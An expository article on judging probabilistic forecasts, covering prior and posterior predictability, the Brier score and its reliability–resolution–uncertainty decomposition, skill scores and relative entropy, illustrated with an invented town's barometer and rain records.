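# The Brier score, relative entropy and the predictability of probabilistic forecasts: why the prior and the posterior both matter

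## What makes an event predictable?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome of an uncertain event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 30% chance of a dry day. Weather services publish these forecasts every day, and seismologists, epidemiologists and entrants in forecasting tournaments also make them. Two measures help people judge them. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what then happened. Relative entropy comes from information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, and measures how far the forecast probabilities have moved from the ones people held beforehand. Those earlier probabilities also determine whether an event counts as predictable in the technical sense, which differs considerably from the ordinary sense of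 the word.

Forecasters use probabilities because some uncertainty always remains. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, traces it to three sources: incomplete and imperfect observations of the present, imperfect models, and outside influences, such as volcanic eruptions, that nobody can foresee more than a few days ahead. DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, conclude that all forecasts of nature should be probabilistic because a probability distribution, which gives the probability of every possible outcome, is the most complete description of uncertainty.

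### Before and after the evidence

An invented town has a weather record of 300 days, 90 of them rainy. On the evening before each day, someone noted whether the barometer showed falling or steady air pressure.

| Barometer the evening before | Rainy days | Dry days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Steady | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All days | 90 | 210 | 300 |

A resident who has not looked at the barometer knows only that it rains on 90 days in 300, and so gives tomorrow a 0.3 chance of rain. The prior distribution, often written q, is the set of probabilities a person holds before using some piece of evidence. Here q is 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. The town's rain record is evidence too, so these probabilities are prior only to the barometer reading. When the prior is the long-run frequency of each outcome, as it usually is in weather and climate work, meteorologists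 call it climatology. Tippett and DelSole give an example in *What is predictability?*, a post for a blog run by the US agency NOAA. Rain fell on 33% of the Fourths of July between 1991 and 2020 in Nyack, New York, so in April the climatological forecast for a Fourth of July picnic there is a 33% chance of rain.

Now the resident checks the barometer and finds it falling. The probabilities a person holds after using the evidence form the posterior distribution, written p, and the way to get from q to p is Bayes' rule:

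P(rain | falling) = P(falling | rain) × P(rain) / P(falling)

The barometer fell before 70 of the 90 rainy days, so P(falling | rain), the probability of a falling barometer given rain, is 7/9. The prior P(rain) is 0.3. The barometer fell before 100 of the 300 days, so P(falling) is 1/3. Multiplying 7/9 by 0.3 and dividing by 1/3 gives P(rain | falling) = 0.7. For a steady barometer, the same steps give (2/9) × 0.3 ÷ (2/3) = 0.1. A falling barometer therefore raises the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.7, and a steady one lowers it to 0.1, provided that future frequencies are similar to those in the record.

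Anyone with the whole table can read 70 out of 100 directly from the top row without using Bayes' rule. The rule is useful when the figures for it come from different sources. A plant pathologist, for example, may know from field trials how often a warning system gives a warning in diseased crops and in healthy ones, and from a separate survey how common the disease is. *Applications of information theory in plant disease management* (2008) uses a disease with a prior probability of 0.16 and shows how a prediction raises or lowers that probability. If the prediction carries no information, the posterior is also 0.16.

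Weather centres do something similar on a large scale. In *Information theory and statistical predictability Part I*, Kleeman treats climatology as the prior. Forecasters then observe the current state of the atmosphere or ocean and run a model forward from it, and the resulting distribution is the posterior.

### Predictable and nearly certain

Tippett and DelSole credit the technical sense of "predictable" to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, for whom predictability is lost once a forecast can no longer be distinguished from climatology. *Predictability and Information Part I* (preprint 2003, journal article 2004), by Timothy DelSole, a climate scientist at George Mason University, begins with a general version of the idea, that an event is predictable if the posterior distribution "differs in any way" from the prior. Rain in the invented town is predictable in this sense because the barometer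 reading always changes its probability from 0.3.

DelSole and Tippett argue that a coin toss is unpredictable because its outcome is independent of anything a forecaster ordinarily observes beforehand, so the forecast stays at 50/50 from one toss to the next. More generally, an outcome y is unpredictable from observations o when p(y | o) = p(y) for all values of o. They reject the explanation that nobody can forecast a toss, because a 50% chance of heads is a forecast and describes the outcomes well. They also reject the explanation that the forecast is only a probability, because the same is true of every forecast of nature.

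In ordinary speech, a predictable event is one that is nearly sure to happen, but climate scientists use the word differently. Tippett and DelSole give the example of a person who walks the same path every morning. Neighbours would call the walk predictable, but a climate scientist would call it unpredictable unless someone could forecast the mornings on which the walker will stray from the path. Accurate forecasts that the sun will rise tomorrow or that winter will be colder than summer do not show predictability in this sense either, because climatology already includes that information.

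Ziha (2013), in *Perceptive Statistical Variability Indicators*, uses "predictable" in its everyday sense. Ziha calculates indices of predictability from a single distribution, which is "fully predictable" when one outcome is certain and the rest are impossible. Ziha tests the indices on ship observations of wave direction. In one area of the eastern Pacific, waves come from the east, south-east or south about 90% of the time, and Ziha calls the directions there highly predictable. In one area of the South Pacific, all eight compass directions are almost equally common, and Ziha calls them unpredictable.

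Under DelSole's definition, those long-run frequencies don't determine whether waves are predictable, because they are only the prior. South Pacific waves are predictable if a chart of today's winds would show which way they will run tomorrow, while eastern Pacific waves are unpredictable if no observation could change their expected frequencies. The everyday sense of "predictable" is still useful for decisions that depend on conditions over decades, such as designing a ship, setting the height of a levee or pricing hurricane insurance. Climatology is the right source for these decisions, although it cannot distinguish one day from another.

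The words "in any way" cover more than a gain in confidence. Kleeman (2011), in *Why does predictability vary from forecast to forecast?*, imagines a place where today's maximum temperature is normally 14°C, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 4°C. A forecast of 14°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C is useful because it is much narrower than the prior. A forecast of 8°C with the usual standard deviation of 4°C is no more confident than the prior, but it is also useful because it indicates an unusually cold day.

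Taken literally, though, "in any way" would make rain predictable even if a forecast moved its chance only from 0.3 to 0.3001. Palmer requires the forecast to be "sufficiently different" from the prior and considers two ways to judge this. A theorist might test whether the difference is statistically significant. A more practical approach is to see whether the difference would change anyone's decision. Palmer's example is an aid agency that worries about a disease which spreads only when some climate variable passes a critical value. The forecast distribution as a whole may look much like climatology, but if it makes that critical value unlikely, the agency can send its scarce resources elsewhere this season, so the forecast is informative for its purposes. DelSole's definition gives the minimum condition for predictability, but it doesn't measure how predictable an event is or establish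 whether the forecast is informative enough to act on.

### Bits and entropy

Information theory starts from how surprising an outcome is, measured in bits. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit and a certain outcome has a surprise of 0 bits. In the invented town, where the prior probability of rain is 0.3, rain has a surprise of log₂(1/0.3), or 1.737 bits, while a dry day has a surprise of only 0.515 bits because it is more likely.

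Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the coin it is 1 bit, since each side has a surprise of 1 bit. For rain it is 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.881 bits. The town's weather is a little less uncertain than a coin toss because dry days are more likely than rainy ones. An event with two outcomes cannot have an entropy above 1 bit.

Ziha describes a way to make such figures easier to picture. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely outcomes that would be just as uncertain. This number is 2 for the coin, about 1.84 for the rain, about 3 for the eight wave directions in the eastern Pacific area and about 8 for those in the South Pacific area. Some authors use natural logarithms instead of base 2 and measure entropy in nats, each equal to 1.443 bits.

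Entropy describes a single distribution, so it fits the everyday sense of "predictable" better than it fits DelSole's. A natural way to bring in the prior is to subtract the posterior's entropy from the prior's. *Predictability, complexity and learning* conditions a prior over possible futures on the past and takes the drop in entropy as the information that the past provides about the future.

### What the forecaster can see, and how far ahead

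Whether an event is predictable depends on the observations available, because the posterior depends on the evidence. Without the barometer, the probability of rain in the invented town stays at 0.3 every day, and rain is as unpredictable as the coin. Tippett and DelSole point out that the coin becomes more predictable with a high-speed camera and the laws of physics, because the camera captures its starting position and speed. DelSole and Tippett give a more consequential example, hurricanes. Before satellites, many storms over the ocean went unseen, and forecasters struggled to predict where they would come ashore. Satellites made the storms more predictable without changing them, because forecasters could now see and track them.

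Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, uses this dependence to define a limit on forecasts. The information a forecaster declares available determines the maximum average drop in entropy that any method can achieve with it, before a method is chosen. Catt credits the underlying identity to DelSole. Summarising the information can lower this maximum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The town's notebook records only "falling" or "steady", so a forecaster with the exact pressure readings could do better, or at worst equally well.

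Lead time, the time between making a forecast and the moment it refers to, matters as much as the observations. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors in describing the current state grow into large ones. In model studies that DelSole and Tippett cite, small errors double in about 1.8 days. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Intraseasonal to Interannual Climate Prediction and Predictability* (2010) reports that Lorenz estimated the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks, and that the estimate still stood.

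Two forecasts in Tippett and DelSole illustrate the limit of predictability. A NOAA model forecast the temperature at one place in Texas, starting from 1 April 1999 and from 1 April 2019. Each forecast was an ensemble of 11 runs with slightly different starting states. For roughly the first week the two ensembles stay well apart, so each forecast contains information specific to its year. By the second week they are nearly indistinguishable. Both still show afternoons warmer than evenings, but that daily cycle is climatology and doesn't count as predictability.

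Predictability need not fall steadily as forecasts look further ahead. Catt calculates it for an artificial series in which each value depends partly on the one just before it and partly on the one twelve steps earlier, as in some monthly data. Given only the latest value, the ceiling on predictability is 0.14 nats (0.20 bits) one step ahead, almost nothing around six steps ahead, and 0.49 nats (0.71 bits) at twelve. Unlike the warmth of summer, this yearly pattern counts towards predictability, because the series has the same climatology in every month and it is departures from that climatology that tend to recur a year later.

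### Predictability and verification

None of these calculations uses the actual outcome. Meteorologists check forecasts against outcomes in a separate step called verification. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by the World Meteorological Organization working group JWGFVR, defines this as assessing the quality of a forecast by comparing it with an observation of what occurred. Verification usually takes many outcomes, because a single rainy day cannot show whether 0.7 was the right probability. A forecaster can assess predictability the evening before the event by comparing the prior and posterior distributions.

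Two forecasters in the invented town show that a forecast's reliability and its distance from the prior are separate properties. One ignores the barometer and announces a 0.3 chance of rain every day. It rains on exactly 30% of the 300 days, so the probabilities match the facts, but nobody learns anything from the forecasts that was not already in the town record. The other announces 0.95 whenever the barometer falls. Those forecasts are far from the prior and sound highly informative, but it rains after only 70% of them, so verification would show that 0.95 is too high.

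Verification that ignores the prior can also mislead. JWGFVR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. The National Research Council describes Finley, a nineteenth-century American who forecast tornadoes and measured his success by the percentage of forecasts that came true. Tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2% of the days, so he would have scored higher by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

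Predictability has sometimes been defined in terms of forecast accuracy, which is assessed by verification. The National Research Council notes that in 1969 Lorenz equated predictability with a limit on how accurate forecasts can be. Lorenz later distinguished intrinsic predictability, how well an optimum procedure could do, from practical predictability, how well people can do with the best procedures they know. The distance between prior and posterior is informative about intrinsic predictability only if the posterior is right. Kleeman therefore assumes a perfect model, one whose only errors come from the starting state. He contrasts relative entropy, which applies to a single ensemble, with the usual skill measures, which need a series of forecasts from different starting states and do not assume a perfect model.

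After building the everyday indices, Ziha briefly mentions both approaches. Ziha describes the Brier score as the common method of verifying probabilistic forecasts, and relative entropy as worth considering for anyone who takes a Bayesian view of prediction, because it involves both the prior and the posterior distribution.

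## How does the Brier score compare probabilities with outcomes?

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, designed his score so that forecasters would have no reason to "hedge". Forecasters who are graded may find it easier to work out which forecast will earn the best grade than to work out the weather, and Brier (1950) used "hedging" to mean choosing a forecast for its grade. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, he proposed asking forecasters for probabilities and averaging the squared errors.

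### Two versions of the score

On each occasion, the forecaster gives a probability to every category of outcome, such as rain and no rain. Afterwards, the category that occurred counts as 1 and every other category as 0. Brier took the difference between the probability and the 1 or 0 in each category, squared it, added up the squares and averaged the totals over all n occasions:

P = (1/n) × Σ (over occasions) Σ (over categories) (f − E)²

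Here f is the forecast probability of a category, and E is 1 if that category occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to no rain, and it rains, the day's score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. A forecaster gets the worst score, 2, by giving a probability of 1 to something that doesn't happen, because the forecast is then off by 1 both in that category and in the one that occurred.

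With only two outcomes, the two squares are always equal, because the forecaster must give to "no rain" whatever probability "rain" does not receive. Most users now count only one of them:

B = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

In this version, p is the probability of the event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rainy day now scores 0.09 instead of 0.18, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. *Brier score*, a documentation page for the forecast-verification software `scores`, describes this as the most commonly used metric for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events.

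Published scores for the same forecasts can differ by a factor of two, depending on the formula. In an example from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, a forecaster gives a 75% chance of snow on one day and 92% on the next, and it snows on both. The forecaster scores 0.034 with the two-outcome formula and 0.069 with Brier's. The Python function *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss* in scikit-learn uses the 0-to-1 scale for two outcomes but, by default, the 0-to-2 scale for three or more. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on football forecasts, halves the three-outcome score and puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Readers can identify the version from the score for always forecasting 50% on two-outcome events, which is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.5 on Brier's.

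Brier's paper includes ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, and he calculated that forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. On the two-outcome scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

### Why honest forecasts have the best expected score

In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe, and strictly proper if announcing any other probability gives a worse expected score.

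The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is b and announces p. With probability b it rains and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − b it stays dry and the score is p². The expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = p² − 2pb + b = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The forecaster's choice of p does not affect b(1 − b). The other part, (p − b)², is 0 when p equals b and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the forecaster honestly reports b.

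Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a difference of 0.1 between the forecast and the true probability adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability and whether the forecast is too high or too low. This can clash with common sense. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has a worse one, 0.1125, although many people would rather hear 25% than be told that the event cannot happen.

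Even a forecaster who knows the true probability b should expect to score b(1 − b), which is 0.21 when the chance of rain is 0.7. Hoessly therefore warns clinical researchers that a score of 0 more likely indicates an error in the analysis than a perfect model, since patients' risks are rarely exactly 0 or 1.

An absolute-error score, which averages the distance between p and y without squaring it, looks just as reasonable, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is

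b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b)

The expected absolute error is a straight line in p, so it is lowest at p = 0 if b is below one half and at p = 1 if b is above it. In the invented town, where rain follows 70% of falling barometer readings and 10% of steady ones, a resident who sees the barometer fall and honestly says 0.7 should expect an absolute error of 0.42. Saying 1 would reduce it to 0.30. Over all 300 days, honest forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1 have an average absolute error of 0.26, while forecasts of 1 and 0 average 0.167. Kolassa also objects, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, that absolute errors would reward forecasters for always saying 0 or 1.

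Squaring the errors reverses the order and favors the honest forecasts. They score 0.13, while the forecasts of 1 and 0, which are wrong on 50 of the 300 days, still score 0.167. Brier predicted that forecasters who tried to beat his system with unjustified zeros and ones would soon find they were "fooling nobody" but themselves.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single average does not show why a forecaster scored well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms that help explain this, building on an earlier two-part split by another meteorologist, Frederick Sanders. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives Murphy's three terms from Sanders's two using the law of total variance, a standard result about averages within groups.

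The derivation starts by grouping the occasions by the probability the forecaster announced. Group k contains a fraction w_k of all occasions. The forecast there was p_k, and the event happened on a fraction o_k of them. The average score within the group is o_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − o_k)p_k². This has the same form as the expected score in the proof of propriety, with the observed frequency o_k in place of the belief b, so it equals (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaging over the groups gives

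B = Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)² + Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k)

Now let q be the overall frequency of the event, which is the weighted average of the o_k. The average of the squares o_k² is larger than q² by the variance of the o_k, so the right-hand sum equals q(1 − q) minus that variance. The result is Murphy's decomposition:

B = Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − q)² + q(1 − q)

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

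The reliability term measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the frequencies that followed them. A large value means the forecasts are unreliable, despite the term's name. Resolution measures how much the event's frequency after each forecast differs from its overall frequency, and a large value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, not on the forecasts, and is largest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time.

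In the invented town, it rains on 30% of days, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The barometer splits the days into two groups, one third with a rain frequency of 0.7 and two thirds with a frequency of 0.1. Resolution is therefore (1/3)(0.7 − 0.3)² + (2/3)(0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.08. A resident who forecasts 0.7 for the first group and 0.1 for the second has a reliability term of 0, so their score is 0 − 0.08 + 0.21 = 0.13.

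An overconfident neighbour reads the same barometer but says 0.9 when it falls and 0.0 when it is steady. The neighbour's resolution is still 0.08, because the forecasts separate the days in the same way. The reliability term is (1/3)(0.9 − 0.7)² + (2/3)(0.0 − 0.1)² = 0.02, which raises the score to 0.15.

| Forecaster | Says when falling | Says when steady | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
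|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident with barometer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Overconfident neighbour | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| All-or-nothing forecaster | 1 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.167 |
| Resident without barometer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the terms as differences between scores. Recalibration replaces each of the neighbour's forecasts with the frequency that followed it, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.0 becomes 0.1. This improves the score from 0.15 to 0.13, and the difference of 0.02 is the reliability term. Always forecasting the overall frequency scores 0.21, which is the uncertainty term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.21 and the recalibrated score of 0.13, which is 0.08. The same subtractions work for other scores, including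 the logarithmic score.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration, that is, closer agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the table, the resident without a barometer is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, while the overconfident neighbour is badly calibrated but scores 0.15. The neighbour scores better because the neighbour's forecasts distinguish wetter days from drier ones, and that gain outweighs the miscalibration. The mistaken claim that a lower score means better calibration is common, and appears in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) and an older version of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss*.

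A lower score means better calibration if resolution and uncertainty stay the same, as they do for the first three forecasters in the table. Otherwise, the score alone cannot show whether a difference comes from calibration, resolution or uncertainty. Hoessly simulated two models whose forecasts were all wrong by 0.1. One model's forecasts were always too high, and the other's were too high or too low at random. Both had a median score of 0.176, although only the model with one-sided errors overstated the average risk.

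Poor reliability and poor resolution need different remedies. Zhu and Ebert note in their guide to verification that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. If the town's neighbour said 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.0, the reliability term would be zero. Changing the numbers in this way would not help the resident who says 0.3 every day, because that forecast does not distinguish one day from another.

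*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Half of all cases have a 90% chance of the event, and the other half have a 10% chance. A classifier that gives 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but it ignores the difference between the two halves, which makes its Brier score 0.16 worse. Only a forecast that distinguishes the two halves can recover the 0.16. Resolution can therefore be seen as the part of the score that depends on the information behind the forecast. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution equals the variance of the recalibrated forecasts, so a forecaster can have high resolution only if the evidence moves the recalibrated probability well away from the overall frequency.

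### Estimating the terms from real forecasts

Forecasters usually check reliability with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability. Reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal, as the resident's two points do at 0.7 and 0.1. The neighbour's point for falling readings is below the diagonal, because rain followed 70% of the forecasts of 0.9, and the point for steady readings is above it. Siegert notes that the reliability term is the weighted average of the squared distances from the points to the diagonal, and that resolution is the same average with distances measured to a horizontal line at the overall frequency.

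Brier's paper already contains the figures for such a diagram. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained after only half of those that gave rain a probability of 0.8 or more, and after 7% of those that gave it less than 0.2. Brier concluded that the forecasts contained real information but that the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale.

With few forecasts, chance can move the points off the diagonal even when the forecasts are reliable. If the town's record covered 30 days instead of 300, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would still have an average reliability term of 0.01, half as large as the neighbour's. Over 300 days the average would be only 0.001. Analysts therefore add consistency bars or bands, which show where the points would probably fall if the forecasts were reliable. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends them, following a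 proposal by Bröcker and Smith. If 0.9 were the right probability, rain would usually follow between about 84 and 96 of the 100 falling readings. It followed only 70, so chance does not plausibly explain the neighbour's error.

Chance inflates the resolution term too, because it makes the groups look more different than they are. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) describes Ferro and Fricker's correction, which subtracts an estimate of this noise from both terms. The estimate for each group is o_k(1 − o_k)/(n_k − 1), where n_k is the number of forecasts in the group. The correction averages these estimates, weighting each group by its size.

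Siegert tested the correction on an artificial event whose true probability took one of six values from 0.05 to 0.55. The simulated forecaster was exactly right for five of them but forecast 1 whenever the probability was 0.55. This error made the true reliability term (0.034) larger than the resolution (0.029), so the forecaster did worse than someone who always forecast 0.3. In 100 samples of 250 forecasts, the uncorrected estimates of both terms were too high by about 0.003 on average, while the corrected estimates were too low by about 0.001 for reliability and 0.0003 for resolution. The corrected estimates vary slightly more from sample to sample and can be negative, which is impossible for the true terms.

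#### Binning

Murphy's grouping works well when a forecaster uses a few round numbers. Computer models produce values such as 0.6137, and often no two forecasts are the same. Each group then holds one occasion, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score no matter how good the forecasts are. The usual solution is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat each bin as a group.

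Binning also distorts the terms. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, but with only a few bins the three terms added up to as much as 25% more. With a single bin, for example, every forecast belongs to one group, so resolution is 0 by definition and the sum reflects none of the forecasts' skill.

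The missing part comes from differences within the bins. Forecasts of 0.61 and 0.69 share a bin, but the event may well happen more often after a forecast of 0.69. Stephenson and colleagues show that the sum is exact only with two extra terms, one for how much the forecasts vary within each bin and one for how closely that variation follows the outcomes. They include both terms in resolution, which makes resolution much less sensitive to the number of bins. Reliability still tends to grow as the bins become narrower.

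The choice of bins can also change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, studied 86 forecasts of rain one day ahead in Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced drastically different diagrams from the same data, so an analyst's view of the method could depend on the number of bins.

#### Letting the data choose the bins

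Dimitriadis and colleagues replace the analyst's choice of bins with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. An algorithm sorts the forecasts in ascending order and starts with each one's outcome, 1 or 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, and it continues until the values never fall. Suppose that forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second value is higher than the third, so the algorithm changes both to 0.5 and stops at 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Forecasts with the same final value form a bin, so the data determine the number and position of the bins. The terms computed from these bins are never negative and always add up exactly to the score.

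In Niamey, the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which estimates the chance of rain from 52 model runs, scored 0.266. This was worse than the 0.244 that always forecasting the overall frequency of rain would have scored. When the ensemble gave a probability between about 17% and 38%, rain followed 12.5% of the time, and when it gave between about 40% and 81%, rain followed 48% of the time. The ensemble's reliability term was 0.066 and its resolution was 0.044. A simple statistical model scored 0.206, with a smaller reliability term (0.017) and a higher resolution (0.056).

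Subtracting the reliability term suggests that recalibration would improve the ensemble's score to 0.200. This is probably too optimistic, because the method fits and tests the recalibration on the same 86 outcomes. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* identifies this bias in decompositions of observed scores generally. A fair test would fit the recalibration on one set of forecasts and test it on another.

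The reliability and resolution terms also depend on the method of recalibration. Siegert's paper on Murphy's decomposition uses 27 years of forecasts of whether Europe's summer would be warmer than the one before. With five bins, reliability was 0.022 and resolution was 0.125. With logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve instead of a separate frequency for each bin, they were 0.010 and 0.113. The Brier score was 0.139 with both methods. With so few forecasts, the five-bin method may be counting chance variation as miscalibration, so a reliability term means little unless the analyst reports how they estimated it.

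### The Brier skill score

A score of 0.13 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the events were to forecast. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast for the same events:

Skill = 1 − B/B_ref

A skill of 0 means no improvement on the reference, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative value means that the reference did better. The usual reference is climatology, the overall frequency of the event, whose Brier score is the uncertainty term. In that case Murphy's decomposition gives

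Skill = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty

The resident with the barometer has a skill of 0.08/0.21 = 0.38, which means the forecasts' Brier score is 38% lower than climatology's. The overconfident neighbour's skill is 0.06/0.21 = 0.29. Someone who says 0.5 every day scores 0.25 and has a skill of −0.19. Skill can also be measured against a reference other than climatology, and a weak reference makes any forecaster look more skilful.

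Someone who always forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain and someone who always forecasts 0.5 both fail to distinguish one day from another, yet their scores differ. Some meteorologists have wanted an "equitable" score, which would treat all such constant forecasts alike. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score that averages a separate penalty for each forecast can do this. A strictly proper score can't because, if it rains on 30% of days, always forecasting 0.3 must have a better expected score than any other constant forecast.

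Turning the Brier score into a skill score can also weaken its protection against hedging. If analysts calculate the reference frequency from the outcomes they use to judge the forecaster, those outcomes affect both B and B_ref, and an honest forecast no longer guarantees the best expected skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the problem disappears as the sample grows. It does not arise if the reference frequency comes from separate data.

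Skill scores are most useful for comparing forecasts of different events, where raw scores can mislead. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis and smoking, using risks estimated from a US health survey. Osteoporosis forecasts that were all 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064. Smoking forecasts that matched every person's true risk had a median of 0.168, which looks worse. But about 7% of the people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked, so climatology would score about 0.065 for osteoporosis and 0.194 for smoking. The skill is therefore close to 0 for the osteoporosis forecasts and about 0.13 for the smoking forecasts. Nobody could improve on those smoking forecasts with the same information, so their low skill comes from the limited predictability of smoking.

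## How does relative entropy compare a forecast with a reference?

A skill score compares a forecast with a reference by how well each matched the outcomes. Relative entropy compares the two sets of probabilities directly, so a forecaster can calculate it before anything has happened. For a forecast p and a prior q, it is

D(p||q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, introduced the measure as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's definition of information, and many authors call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

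### The cost of coding with the wrong probabilities

Suppose a clerk in the invented town reports each day's weather to a distant office as a string of 0s and 1s, and wants the messages to be as short as possible. An efficient code gives short messages to common outcomes and long ones to rare outcomes. Ideally, an outcome with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is also its surprise. The prior probability of rain is 0.3, so a code based on the town record uses 1.737 bits for each rainy day and 0.515 bits for each dry day. These averages can be fractions of a bit because the clerk can encode many days in one message.

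Now suppose the clerk reports only on days after a falling barometer, when it rains 70% of the time. The old code costs an average of 0.7 × 1.737 + 0.3 × 0.515 = 1.370 bits a day. A code designed for a 0.7 chance of rain would cost 0.881 bits, the entropy of the posterior. By coding with the prior when the posterior is true, the clerk wastes 0.489 bits a day, or about 49 bits over 100 days. This waste is the relative entropy, because for any p and q

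Σ p log₂(1/q) − Σ p log₂(1/p) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

After a steady barometer, the code based on the prior uses an average of 0.637 bits a day and the best code uses 0.469, so the relative entropy is 0.168 bits. A falling barometer changes the chance of rain by 0.4, twice as much as a steady one, but the relative entropy is nearly three times as large.

According to Cover's *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, a code designed for q that uses a whole number of bits per message has an average length of at least H + D bits and less than H + D + 1, where H is the entropy of p.

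Cover also interprets relative entropy as the average weight of evidence for one distribution over another. Suppose an official distrusts the barometer and gives rain a 0.3 chance after a falling reading, as on any other day, while the resident gives it 0.7. A rainy day is then 7/3 times as probable under the resident's forecast, so it adds log₂(7/3), or 1.222 bits, of evidence for the resident, while a dry day adds 1.222 bits for the official. If the resident is right, 70% of these days are rainy, so the evidence for the resident grows by 0.4 × 1.222 = 0.489 bits a day on average. After ten falling readings it averages 4.9 bits, enough to turn even odds into odds of about 30 to 1.

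### Properties of relative entropy

Some outcomes pull the sum down. On a falling barometer, rain contributes +0.856 bits and a dry day contributes −0.367. The total can never be negative, though, because no code beats the one designed for the true probabilities. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, prove this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a set of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

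−D(p||q) = Σ p log₂(q/p) ≤ log₂ Σ p(q/p) = log₂ Σ q ≤ log₂ 1 = 0

The averages here are weighted by the probabilities p, and the sums cover only outcomes with p greater than zero. The average of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the average only if q/p is the same for all these outcomes. Since p and q each add up to 1, relative entropy is therefore zero exactly when p and q are identical, which is when the event is unpredictable in DelSole's sense.

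Relative entropy is infinite if the forecast gives some probability to an outcome that the prior gives none. If it had never snowed in the town, for example, a prior copied from the record would give snow a probability of 0, and even a one-in-a-million forecast of snow would make relative entropy infinite. A sensible prior therefore leaves some probability for events that have not happened yet. When the prior gives every outcome some probability, relative entropy cannot exceed the surprise of the least likely outcome under the prior. In the town, where rain is the less likely outcome, the maximum is 1.737 bits, for a forecast that gives rain a probability of 1.

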